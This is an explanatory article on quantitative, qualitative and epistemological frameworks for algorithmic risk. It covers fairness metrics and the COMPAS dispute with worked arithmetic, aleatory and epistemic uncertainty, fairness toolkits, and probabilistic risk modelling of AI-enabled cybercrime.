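# Quantitative, qualitative and epistemological frameworks for assessing algorithmic risk

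## Algorithmic risk and the three families of methods

Algorithmic risk is the possibility that a machine learning system, as people build and use it, harms individuals, groups or society. Such a system derives its rules from examples, unlike older software, which follows rules a programmer wrote. Companies and public bodies use machine learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, a benefit payment or a job interview, so one flaw can affect everyone the system assesses.

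Methods for finding and managing these harms fall roughly into three families. Quantitative frameworks produce a number, such as an error rate or an expected loss. Qualitative frameworks produce a reasoned description, such as a record of how a dataset was created or a list of affected people's concerns. Epistemological frameworks, named after the theory of knowledge, examine who gets to define a harm, what categories they use and whose evidence they rely on.

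### One hiring screen, three questions

Employers with more applicants than interview slots often buy software that ranks or rejects candidates before anyone meets them. *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2021) examines four such products. One, Pymetrics, collected scores from online games that applicants and workers played, and screened applicants in or out based on their gameplay.

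An auditor using a quantitative method would compare the share of women applicants who pass the screen with the share of men who do. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes a common rule of thumb that the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. If 30% of men and 21% of women pass, the ratio is 0.7 and the screen fails the test.

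A qualitative assessor would interview the developers and hiring managers about what the tool is for, where it sits in the hiring process, and what managers do with its output. The answers can change what the ratio means. Sloane and colleagues give the example of an employer that uses two tools in sequence, one to invite people to apply and one to rank their résumés. If the outreach tool passes over women, the shortlist will still have too few women even if the ranking tool treats every applicant evenly, and an audit of the ranking tool alone would miss the problem.

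Someone using an epistemological framework would ask why anyone believes that a game reveals how well a person will do a job. Sloane and colleagues call this the question of a tool's "epistemological roots", and they propose to answer it through archival research, interviews and fieldwork among the people who make and use the tool. They trace the assumption behind Pymetrics to eugenics, particularly its idea that ability is innate and that testing can reveal it. The assumption's discredited origin does not show that the scores fail to predict job performance; showing that would require comparing the scores with performance. Sloane and colleagues seem to accept this, since they want their historical questions to inform tests of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures its intended concept. They present their method as a proposal whose effect on actual harms nobody has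 yet evaluated.

Still, the question about roots reveals a problem that counting women and men cannot. A screen that selected applicants at random would, over enough applicants, easily pass the 80% comparison, but it would give the employer no information about any of them.

### Harm, hazard and risk

In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) argued that most assessment frameworks and draft laws define "risk", "impact" and "harm" poorly, and warned that assessors may, as a result, find only the harms that are easy to measure.

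Safety engineers have had working definitions of hazard and risk for decades. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers of the most advanced AI systems should argue that those systems are safe, uses the same definitions. Severity is how bad the harm is for those who suffer it. In the ISO/IEC scheme, probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the hiring screen, exposure is the number of people who must pass through it, the hazardous event is a wrong rejection, and an appeal to a human recruiter can limit the damage.

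The engineers' definition of harm fits algorithmic risk less well. ISO/IEC limit harm to damage to people's health, property or the environment, and a good candidate who never gets an interview has not directly suffered any such damage. Algorithmic risk needs a broader definition of harm as the loss of something a person values, such as health, money, standing or rights.

The difference between hazard and harm matters in machine learning, though the two are easily confused. A 2025 review by Rismani and colleagues links them in a chain that starts with a system's observable attributes, such as the pass rate for each group. A hazard arises when an attribute leaves its acceptable range, for example when the ratio of pass rates between groups drops below 0.8. Harm is what may follow in a person's life, such as a qualified woman not getting the job. The review covered 791 measures of ethical qualities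 such as fairness and privacy, drawn from 257 computing articles, and found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or a dataset, to a harm that users experienced. The search for articles ended in early 2024, so later work may have filled part of this gap. On this evidence, a poor fairness score is a warning, and finding out whether anyone was harmed requires other evidence.

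Risk analysts still build on a definition from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick were engineering consultants who drew many of their examples from nuclear power. They held that a risk analysis consists of the answers to three questions:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Write sᵢ for a scenario, pᵢ for its probability and xᵢ for the damage it would do. The risk is then the whole list of triplets:

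R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The hazard is the set of pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ) left when the probabilities are removed. Kaplan and Garrick use the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

Many people reduce the list to one figure. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page in an engineering textbook, gives the usual method, which is to multiply the probability of an undesired event by its consequences. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading and insisted on "probability *and* consequence". Suppose a hiring screen has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting 2 good applicants this year, and a separate 0.1% chance of a software fault that wrongly rejects 1,000. Both products equal one expected wrong rejection, yet no employer would plan for the two in the same way. To keep this difference,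 which the single figure loses, Kaplan and Garrick use a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. If the two scenarios exclude each other, the curve gives 50.1% for 2 or more wrong rejections and 0.1% for 1,000.

The definition is weakest on the question of what can happen, because nobody can list every scenario. Kaplan and Garrick conceded this to critics of a large reactor safety study. They proposed adding a category, "other", for all the scenarios the analysts had not thought of, and estimating its probability partly from the years of operation without such a surprise. This is reasonable for a type of power plant with a long record, but a new hiring product has hardly any record. Even a well-judged probability for "other" would not identify what to guard against. Somebody has to supply the missing scenarios, and rejected applicants are among the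 people most likely to know some of them.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Analysts commonly split the uncertainty in such estimates in two. Aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin *alea*, a die, is variation that remains however much one knows, as in repeated throws of dice. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, is uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which more evidence could reduce. (The term has little to do with an epistemological framework beyond the shared root. Epistemic uncertainty concerns how much an analyst knows about a quantity; an epistemological framework concerns whose knowledge counts.)

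Kaplan and Garrick made a similar distinction in the fuller version of their definition. Each scenario has a frequency, the rate at which it would occur over many repetitions, and the analyst draws a probability curve over the values that this frequency might take. If an auditor follows 40 qualified applicants and finds that the screen wrongly rejected 2, which applicants are wrongly rejected may be close to chance, but 40 cases are too few to tell whether the long-run rate is 2% or 12%. Four thousand cases would narrow the range considerably.

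The split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the analyst's choices. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which people normally treat as pure chance. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, and the same uncertainty would then count as epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatory uncertainty. For example, two job applicants with identical game scores may perform very differently at work. More scores from the same game will never distinguish them, but a trial day on the job might.

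*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty comes entirely from ignorance, yet no amount of ordinary training data removes it. Its constructed example has no randomness, and the only uncertainty is which of two equally likely states holds. The usual data never distinguish them, but a single observation of another kind does. Hiring is a rough real-world parallel. An employer sees how the people it hired perform, but not how rejected applicants would have performed. Another million records of hired staff would leave the performance of rejected applicants largely unknown, while hiring a few applicants whom the screen had turned down would begin to reveal it.

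Researchers disagree about what counts as high epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case where the evidence leaves only two candidate models, which completely disagree. Epistemic uncertainty is high in this case if it is defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many candidates remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradictory and offers a replacement. The distinction is still useful to a risk assessor, mainly as a prompt to ask what observation would remove the doubt and whether anyone could make it.

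### Where the three-way division comes from

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) divides frameworks for assessing algorithmic risk into quantitative, qualitative and epistemological ones. The paper is a study of safety engineering for machine learning, published at the 2023 CHI conference on human–computer interaction. The division appears in a single sentence of the introduction, which cites nine works as examples but does not define the categories, so readers have to infer the definitions from those works.

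The two quantitative works are an ontology (a structured catalogue) of fairness metrics by Franklin and colleagues and a study of open-source fairness toolkits by Lee and Singh. A fairness metric, like the 0.7 above, is a statistic that compares how a system treats different groups. In the four qualitative works, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets to document datasets, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards to document trained models, Raji and colleagues set out a procedure for audits inside a company, and Liao, Gruen and Miller studied what users ask of an AI system's explanations. The three epistemological works are a critical race methodology for algorithmic fairness by Hanna and colleagues, a paper on decolonial theory and AI by Mohamed, Png and Isaac, and a proposal by Ehsan and colleagues for "social transparency" in AI systems.

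The boundaries between these families are loose. Later in the same paper, Rismani and colleagues describe model cards, datasheets and auditing tools as "mixed-method", meaning both qualitative and quantitative. Two of the nine works, by Liao's group and Ehsan's, deal with explaining AI systems to people but are in different families. Rismani and colleagues also write that the epistemological perspectives, one of the three families, "do not explicitly assess risk", though they provide theoretical grounds for examining and mitigating it.

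Other work divides the field in two. In the 2025 review, which has the same lead author, Rismani and colleagues sort newer assessments of AI ethics into largely qualitative ones and quantitative measures, with no epistemological category. A Hoover Institution paper on risk analysis distinguishes quantitative analysis, which produces numbers, from qualitative assessment, which generally produces adjectives such as "small". Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, distinguishes risk that experts calculate from risk that stakeholders work out through social and political dialogue. (A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses, oversees or is affected by a system.) He prefers dialogue and argues that the choice between the two approaches determines which evidence, harms and experts count.

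Budish is right about the stakes but less fair to quantitative methods. He associates quantification with false certainty, yet Kaplan and Garrick designed their definition of risk to display uncertainty, using a family of curves instead of a single number. His point about who counts is hard to place in schemes that divide methods only into quantitative and qualitative, since both an expert calculation and a stakeholder meeting can leave people out. That is a reason to keep the epistemological family separate, even if its members assess no risks themselves.

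Kaplan and Garrick's triplets help to show how the families relate. Estimates of probability and loss supply the pᵢ and the xᵢ. Fairness metrics mostly only signal that a hazard may be present. Interviews, documentation and consultation add scenarios to the list and describe what the damage would be like for the people who bear it. Epistemological writers ask who drew up the list and what they were in a position to see. Kaplan and Garrick had a version of this last concern, since they held that risk is relative to the observer. Their example was a man in Los Angeles who would have seen no danger in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. They thought sharing information would resolve such differences, because two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same assessment. The epistemological writers mainly dispute whether the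 people who assess a system and the people who live with it ever have the same evidence.

The families therefore address partly different questions, and ranking them makes little sense without considering what each method is for. They can be compared on three criteria: measurement, elicitation of concerns and philosophical grounding. Measurement concerns whether a method produces a figure that others can check, and whether that figure captures the concept it stands for. Elicitation concerns whether the method includes a planned procedure for drawing out what people around the system know, fear or estimate. Philosophical grounding concerns whether the method's users can state and defend the ideas of harm and knowledge behind it. The 80% comparison gives the hiring auditor a figure that anyone with the records can check, but it elicits no concerns. That is a reasonable limit for a statistic,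 as long as the employer does not present the figure as proof that the screen harms nobody.

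## Measuring unfairness with statistics

The 80% comparison is one of many fairness metrics. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, put the number at more than 70. Advocates argue that these metrics expose unintended disparities, that outsiders can repeat the measurements, and that people can use them to compare a system with the human process it replaces. A dispute over software used in American courts illustrates both these strengths and the main difficulty, which is that reasonable metrics can contradict each other.

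### The case for fairness metrics

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The reporters compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high-risk score.

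Error rates can differ between groups without anyone intending it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, describe a scoring rule that has no access to a person's group but can still be biased between groups, because the groups differ in the information the rule uses. Someone who read the rule or questioned its designers might find nothing wrong, but counting the errors in each group would reveal the difference.

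ProPublica also published its data, so others could check the result. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants and found the same imbalance. Most of ProPublica's critics disputed its choice of measure, not its counting. Piorkowski and colleagues compare this kind of assessment to a home inspection, in which the inspector can test the finished house without having watched the builders. They work at IBM, which makes a leading fairness toolkit, so they have a stake in the idea. But New York City has acted on similar reasoning in its law on hiring software, which requires independent audits for disparate impact and publication of the results, though it sets no pass mark.

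An auditor can calculate the same rates from records of decisions by judges or recruiters and check whether the system improves on them. Chouldechova ends her paper by citing a large literature in which statistical risk instruments tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, and she argues for correcting the instruments rather than abandoning them. Greater overall accuracy does not show that errors are spread evenly across groups, so the separate rates for each group still matter.

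### Four criteria and their formulas

The common metrics all come from four counts. For a hiring screen they are:

| | Passes the screen | Does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Could do the job | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| Could not do the job | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

An auditor makes this table separately for each group and compares one of four rates:

| Criterion | Rate | Formula |
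|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio (disparate impact) | Share of all applicants who pass, in the disadvantaged group divided by the advantaged one | [(TP + FP) / all applicants] ÷ [the same for the other group] |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of unsuitable applicants who pass | FPR = FP / (FP + TN) |
| Equal true positive rates | Share of suitable applicants who pass | TPR = TP / (TP + FN) |
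| Equal precision | Share of those who pass who are suitable | PPV = TP / (TP + FP) |

PPV stands for positive predictive value, another name for precision. A related criterion, calibration, applies to scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. If a score is calibrated across groups, people who score a 7 have the same likelihood of the outcome whichever group they belong to.

The right criterion depends partly on the decision's consequences. A false negative harms a job applicant, while a false positive harms a defendant if a high-risk score means a longer sentence. Some courts use risk scores to direct support to people, in which case a high score may help the defendant. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The selection-rate ratio also has the practical advantage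 of needing no data on outcomes, whereas the other three require the auditor to know who could have done the job.

### Why the criteria conflict

Northpointe answered ProPublica by showing that COMPAS had equal precision, meaning that black and white defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at about the same rate. Simple arithmetic shows how ProPublica and Northpointe were both right.

Suppose a lender uses a classifier to flag applicants who will default, and refuses everyone it flags. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. The base rate, meaning the share who really would default, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a precision of 0.8.

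| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Correct flags (80% of defaulters) | 400 | 160 |
| All flags (correct flags ÷ 0.8) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B, although the classifier is equally precise for both groups and catches the same share of defaulters in each.

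The general formula takes three steps. Write p for the base rate and N for the size of the group.

1. The number of true positives is TP = TPR × p × N.
2. Since PPV = TP / (TP + FP), the number of false positives is FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p) × N people who would repay.

Putting these together gives the relation that Chouldechova published:

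FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates.

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By the formula, if precision and true positive rates were equal, those base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap.

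Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can meet three fairness conditions together only if both groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. The first condition is calibration within each group. For example, 30% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3 should have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not have it also receive the same average score in both groups.

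The lender's figures are enough to show the proof. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would default, with x and y the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in each group add up to its number of defaulters:

- Group A: 500x + 500y = 500
- Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who would repay scores 0 and everyone who would default scores 1. That is perfect prediction. With equal base rates the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. (For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova's formula leaves one more way out, a classifier that never makes a false positive.)

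### What the theorem forces and what it leaves open

The lender has to let one of the rates differ. Chouldechova sets out the options, and the formula gives their cost in this example:

| Rate that differs | Group A | Group B | Rates that stay equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | Precision 80%, true positive rate 80% |
| True positive rate | 20% | 80% | Precision 80%, false positive rate 5% |
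| Precision | 80% | 50% | True positive rate 80%, false positive rate 20% |

If the true positive rates differ, the lender misses 400 of the 500 defaulters in group A. If precision differs, the lender wrongly refuses 160 people in group B instead of 40, and nobody in group A is better off. A system can therefore satisfy a fairness criterion by treating one group worse, and an auditor who sees only that the rates are equal will not notice this.

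Any one of these criteria can be met on its own. They conflict because base rates differ, and that difference would remain if nobody measured anything. The theorem therefore does not support some critics' view that fairness metrics should be abandoned. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result applies equally to human decision-makers. A court that went back to unaided judges would face the same trade-off, and would probably know less about how the judges were making it.

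The size of the conflict varies from case to case. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a system can nearly meet all their conditions only if it is close to one of the two exceptions, but real cases may be fairly close. If group B's base rate were 45% instead of 20%, its false positive rate would be about 16%, against 20% in group A. For COMPAS, Chouldechova found that equalising false positive rates at the precision seen for white defendants would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders. Letting precision differ even slightly between the groups gave a much wider range of options, and she thinks this may sometimes be best.

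The theorem does not show which criterion to choose, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately recommend none. One response is to base the choice on the setting, as Baumann (2025) does in a doctoral thesis that derives separate fairness criteria for particular areas of application. A lender worried about refusing reliable people would start with false positive rates, while an employer worried about overlooking good candidates would start with true positive rates. Amsterdam's officials faced the same choice when they tested a welfare algorithm for bias. Deciding how large a gap between groups to accept is a further value judgement.

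A vendor can choose from more than 70 fairness metrics, so it has many chances to find one that its product passes. The metrics are less varied than their number suggests. Earlier research sorted 26 metrics for classifiers into seven groups, with the metrics in each group measuring much the same thing. An auditor or regulator can also prevent a vendor from picking a favorable metric by naming the metric before anyone sees the results, as New York City did.

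### From a gap in rates to a harm

Chouldechova says plainly that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Still, she shows how a gap in error rates could turn into a loss. Suppose every high-risk defendant receives the maximum sentence and every other defendant the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups is then:

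(maximum − minimum) × (FPR in one group − FPR in the other)

With false positive rates of 20% and 5%, and sentences of either 12 months or none, people in the first group would serve 1.8 months more on average. This calculation links measurement to harm, and Rismani and colleagues could not find such a link in the computing literature in their 2025 review. The link is hypothetical, however, because judges do not sentence by such a rule.

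Chouldechova also tested whether a gap reflects legitimate differences between the groups, such as longer criminal records, as defenders of a system may argue. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

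A harder problem is that the recorded outcome may be wrong. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but the data record only whether the authorities caught someone. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the recorded base rates are distorted, and so are the precision and error rates that auditors calculate from the same data. Part of the difference in base rates that the theorem depends on could be a product of policing.

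Biased outcome data seems a more serious objection than the theorem. An auditor can see the conflict between criteria in the figures, but cannot tell from them that a recorded outcome is wrong. The selection-rate ratio avoids this problem because it ignores outcomes, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a good screen from a random one. Chouldechova treats biased outcome data as a key limitation of her analysis and offers no solution.

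### Intersecting groups and small samples

People belong to several groups at once, and a system can treat each group evenly while treating a combination of them badly. Suppose 100 people in each of four groups go through a hiring screen:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 pass | 40 pass | 30% |
| Black | 40 pass | 20 pass | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Black women pass at half the rate of white women, even though men and women pass at the same rate overall, as do black and white applicants. An auditor who checked sex and race separately would report two ratios of 1.0 and miss this gap.

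Testing every combination of characteristics soon produces very small groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 combinations. If 960 applicants are spread evenly across them, each group has 12 people. Suppose the screen treats everyone alike and passes 30%. By chance alone, about 20 of the 80 groups will have two passes or fewer, which puts them below 80% of the overall rate, so they would look like failures to the auditor.

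Statisticians can correct for running many tests. *RISED* (2026), a proposed evaluation framework for medical decision software, includes the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. With 80 tests and the usual 5% standard, the most extreme result must have a probability below 0.05/80, or about 0.0006, of arising by chance. This prevents most false alarms, but it also misses real problems in small groups. If nobody in a group of 12 passed, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 0.014, so the test would not count it as evidence of unfairness.

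Chouldechova ran into a milder form of this problem. Under her hypothetical sentencing rules, black defendants received longer sentences than white defendants at every charge level except the most serious, where the sample was too small for a significant result. An auditor can collect data for longer, or report a range instead of a single ratio so that readers can see how uncertain the estimate is. For the smallest groups, talking to the 12 applicants may be more informative than any test.

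### What the toolkits compute and how developers use them

Developers seldom need to program these formulas themselves because free toolkits include them. The best known are IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and Fairlearn, which Microsoft researchers designed and volunteers now maintain. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) lists disparate impact, statistical parity difference and equal opportunity difference among AIF360's metrics. Disparate impact is the ratio of two groups' selection rates, statistical parity difference is the difference between those rates, and equal opportunity difference is the difference between the groups' true positive rates.

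The toolkits also offer algorithms for reducing bias. Some change the training data, for example by giving certain records more weight. Others add a fairness constraint during training, and still others adjust the trained model's outputs.

Lee and Singh (2021) compared six fairness toolkits and asked practitioners about them through a focus group, interviews and a survey. *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Thirunahari's slide presentation on their paper, lists the gaps they found. The toolkits were hard to learn and gave little guidance on which metric to choose. Their results either overwhelmed users or oversimplified the matter, and needed translating for non-technical colleagues. They covered only part of the process of building a model, provided little information about possible remedies, and were difficult to adapt to a particular use or fit into existing software.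 Lee's doctoral thesis, *Context-conscious fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle* (2022), makes the broader criticism that many of these toolkits' approaches address a narrowly defined technical problem.

*seeBias* (2025), which presents a rival toolkit, finds that the flexibility of AIF360 and Fairlearn still makes them hard for newcomers to use, and that neither directly offers calibration checks. The omission is notable because calibration was one of the main defences of COMPAS. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) notes that the toolkits come with only a few illustrative datasets.

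Maintenance is also uneven. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra et al., 2025) found 62 open-source fairness tools, of which developers were actively maintaining 32% in 2024. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares et al., 2025) found that 53% of such projects became inactive within three years. AIF360 and Fairlearn were among the exceptions and attracted steady interest from users, so the failures matter less than the percentages suggest.

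*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners, only three of whom described using explicit fairness metrics. Most of the others relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, or did little or no checking. Accuracy is a poor substitute for fairness metrics because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. In the lending example, the classifier is right for 80% of group A and 92% of group B, but neither figure shows which reliable borrowers it turns away.

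For *Fairness Set and Forgotten* (October 2025), Cannavale, Voria and colleagues examined code rather than asking people. They searched GitHub, a site where developers share software, and found 1,096 candidate projects that imported a fairness toolkit, but only 20 remained after they removed those that were not practical applications. Developers in these projects mostly used the toolkits to measure bias and rarely to reduce it, and the few attempts to reduce it tended to come late and were soon removed. The measuring code was usually added early and then stayed almost unchanged, a pattern the researchers call "set-and-forget". Twenty public projects reveal little about what companies do in private, and unchanged code may not mean neglect, since a metric programmed once can run every time developers retrain the model.

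## Estimating the probability and cost of harm

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the likelihood and cost of a particular harm, even one that has never happened, whereas fairness metrics compare groups. Engineers developed the method for nuclear power and spaceflight, and researchers are now adapting it to AI, so far mainly for deliberate misuse such as cybercrime.

### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

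The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Severe reactor accidents were too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them, so the analysts broke an accident down into smaller events, gave each one a probability, and combined these into an estimate for the whole. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) calls the study the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

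A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose a company wants to know the chance that a particular attacker steals its customer records. The attacker has to get into the network and then copy the records out. The attacker can get in by tricking an employee, which works 10% of the time, or by exploiting a software flaw, which works 5% of the time. If the attacker tries both, and neither affects the other, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%. If copying the records out then works 40% of the time, the chance of a theft is 0.145 × 0.40 = 5.8%. Engineers call a junction between alternatives an OR gate, and one where every event must happen an AND gate.

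An event tree starts from one event and works forwards to its possible outcomes. Suppose employees click on 100 malicious links a year. Antivirus software stops 90 of the attacks, security staff catch 7 of the remaining 10, and backups allow a quick recovery from 2 of the last 3. The tree then has four outcomes: 90 clicks with no effect, 7 minor clean-ups, 2 short disruptions and 1 serious loss.

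The simplest arithmetic for both kinds of tree treats events as independent, but events often share a cause. If an attack has two independent steps that each succeed half the time, the whole attack succeeds 25% of the time. Now suppose half the attackers are skilled and complete any step 90% of the time, while the rest complete it 10% of the time. Each step still succeeds half the time overall, but the whole attack succeeds 41% of the time.

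A Bayesian network is a diagram of such connections. Each node stands for an event or condition, such as the attacker's skill, and arrows show what it influences. Analysts can update the network as evidence comes in. In this example, once an attacker completes one step, the chance that the attacker is skilled rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance of completing the other step rises from 50% to 82%.

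These networks become expensive as they grow. An event with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 separate probabilities, one for each combination. Jackson and colleagues also note that standard networks cannot directly represent feedback, as when defenders adapt to attackers who then adapt to them. (Safety engineers have other techniques, such as FMEA and STPA, which serve mainly to find hazards.)

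### Why AI is harder to assess than a reactor

Engineers can estimate how likely a power grid is to fail by looking up how often each transformer or breaker fails and combining the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a modern AI system does not divide into parts like these, and further training can change how it behaves. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs. General-purpose systems also operate in open-ended settings, so analysts cannot specify their possible failures as fully as engineers can specify those of a reactor.

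AI companies have mostly measured capabilities instead. Their safety frameworks set a level of ability, for example in hacking, at which the company must add safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that a capability is only a source of risk. A model that writes excellent malicious code may cause little extra damage if few criminals use it, or if ordinary defences still stop them. Murray and most of his co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. The paper proposes modelling the whole path from the capability to the damage, in six steps.

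### SaferAI's six steps

Analysts first choose scenarios. They combine types of attacker, target and method of attack, which gave 560 combinations for cybercrime. They then keep a small set, favouring attacks that have been common and dropping unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded military target.

Analysts next break each scenario into parameters. For misuse, these are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Analysts usually break down the chance of success by stage, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Smaller parts are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most. But experts may each picture a different way of carrying out a stage, so their combined figures may not describe any attack that could happen.

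The third step is to set a baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful AI. Analysts estimate it from past attack rates, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews the result. SaferAI tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three errors. Suppose 100 criminals each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The baseline is then 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $200,000 = $2 million a year.

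In the fourth step, analysts pick indicators of what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They also considered trials that compare people's performance with and without AI. These trials give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and their results go out of date with each new model. Benchmarks are cheap enough for anyone to run on every model, though they may have little to do with the parameter they are supposed to help estimate.

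The fifth step estimates the change that AI makes, through a formal elicitation of expert judgement. Analysts show experts a benchmark task and ask them to suppose that it is the hardest task an AI can reliably do, and that the criminals have full access to that AI. The experts then estimate the parameter, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group and then revise their answers. Suppose that in the invented example they arrive at these figures:

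| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $2 million | $4.32 million |

The expected damage more than doubled, even though no parameter rose by more than 50%, because the increases multiply (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 2.16).

The sixth step combines the estimates and their uncertainty. Suppose the experts' best guess for the chance of success is 3%, with a range of 1% to 9%. The expected damage then ranges from $1.44 million to $12.96 million. The low end is below the $2 million baseline, so the experts have not ruled out that AI makes these criminals less effective.

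Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate which values within a range are likely. A computer draws a success rate at random, picking values near the best guess more often, and calculates the damage. A rate of 2.5% gives $3.6 million in damage, and 5% gives $7.2 million. After thousands of draws, the share of results above a given figure is the estimated probability that the damage will exceed it.

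The average of these draws can differ from the best guess. One of the curves SaferAI uses, called PERT, has a mean of:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

For a range of 1% to 9% with a best guess of 3%, the mean is 3.67%, because the high end is further from the best guess than the low end and pulls the average up. This puts the expected damage at $5.28 million, compared with $4.32 million if only the best guess is used. On the same curve, there is about an 11% chance that the expected damage exceeds $8 million and about a 2% chance that it is below the baseline.

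In the full method, every parameter varies at once. Each draw takes all its values from a single expert, so an expert's pessimism about attackers stays paired with that expert's pessimism about damage. The draws represent only epistemic uncertainty about the true rates. Murray and colleagues left out aleatory variation to keep the model simple. With such variation, criminals who make 720 attempts a year at a success rate of exactly 3% might succeed 15 times one year and 28 times the next.

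### Bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues think precise probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of accuracy. They ask assessors to choose instead from nine bands of likelihood, most of which cover a tenfold range, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. They also define six levels of severity, from at least one death or $10 million of damage to at least 500 million deaths. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

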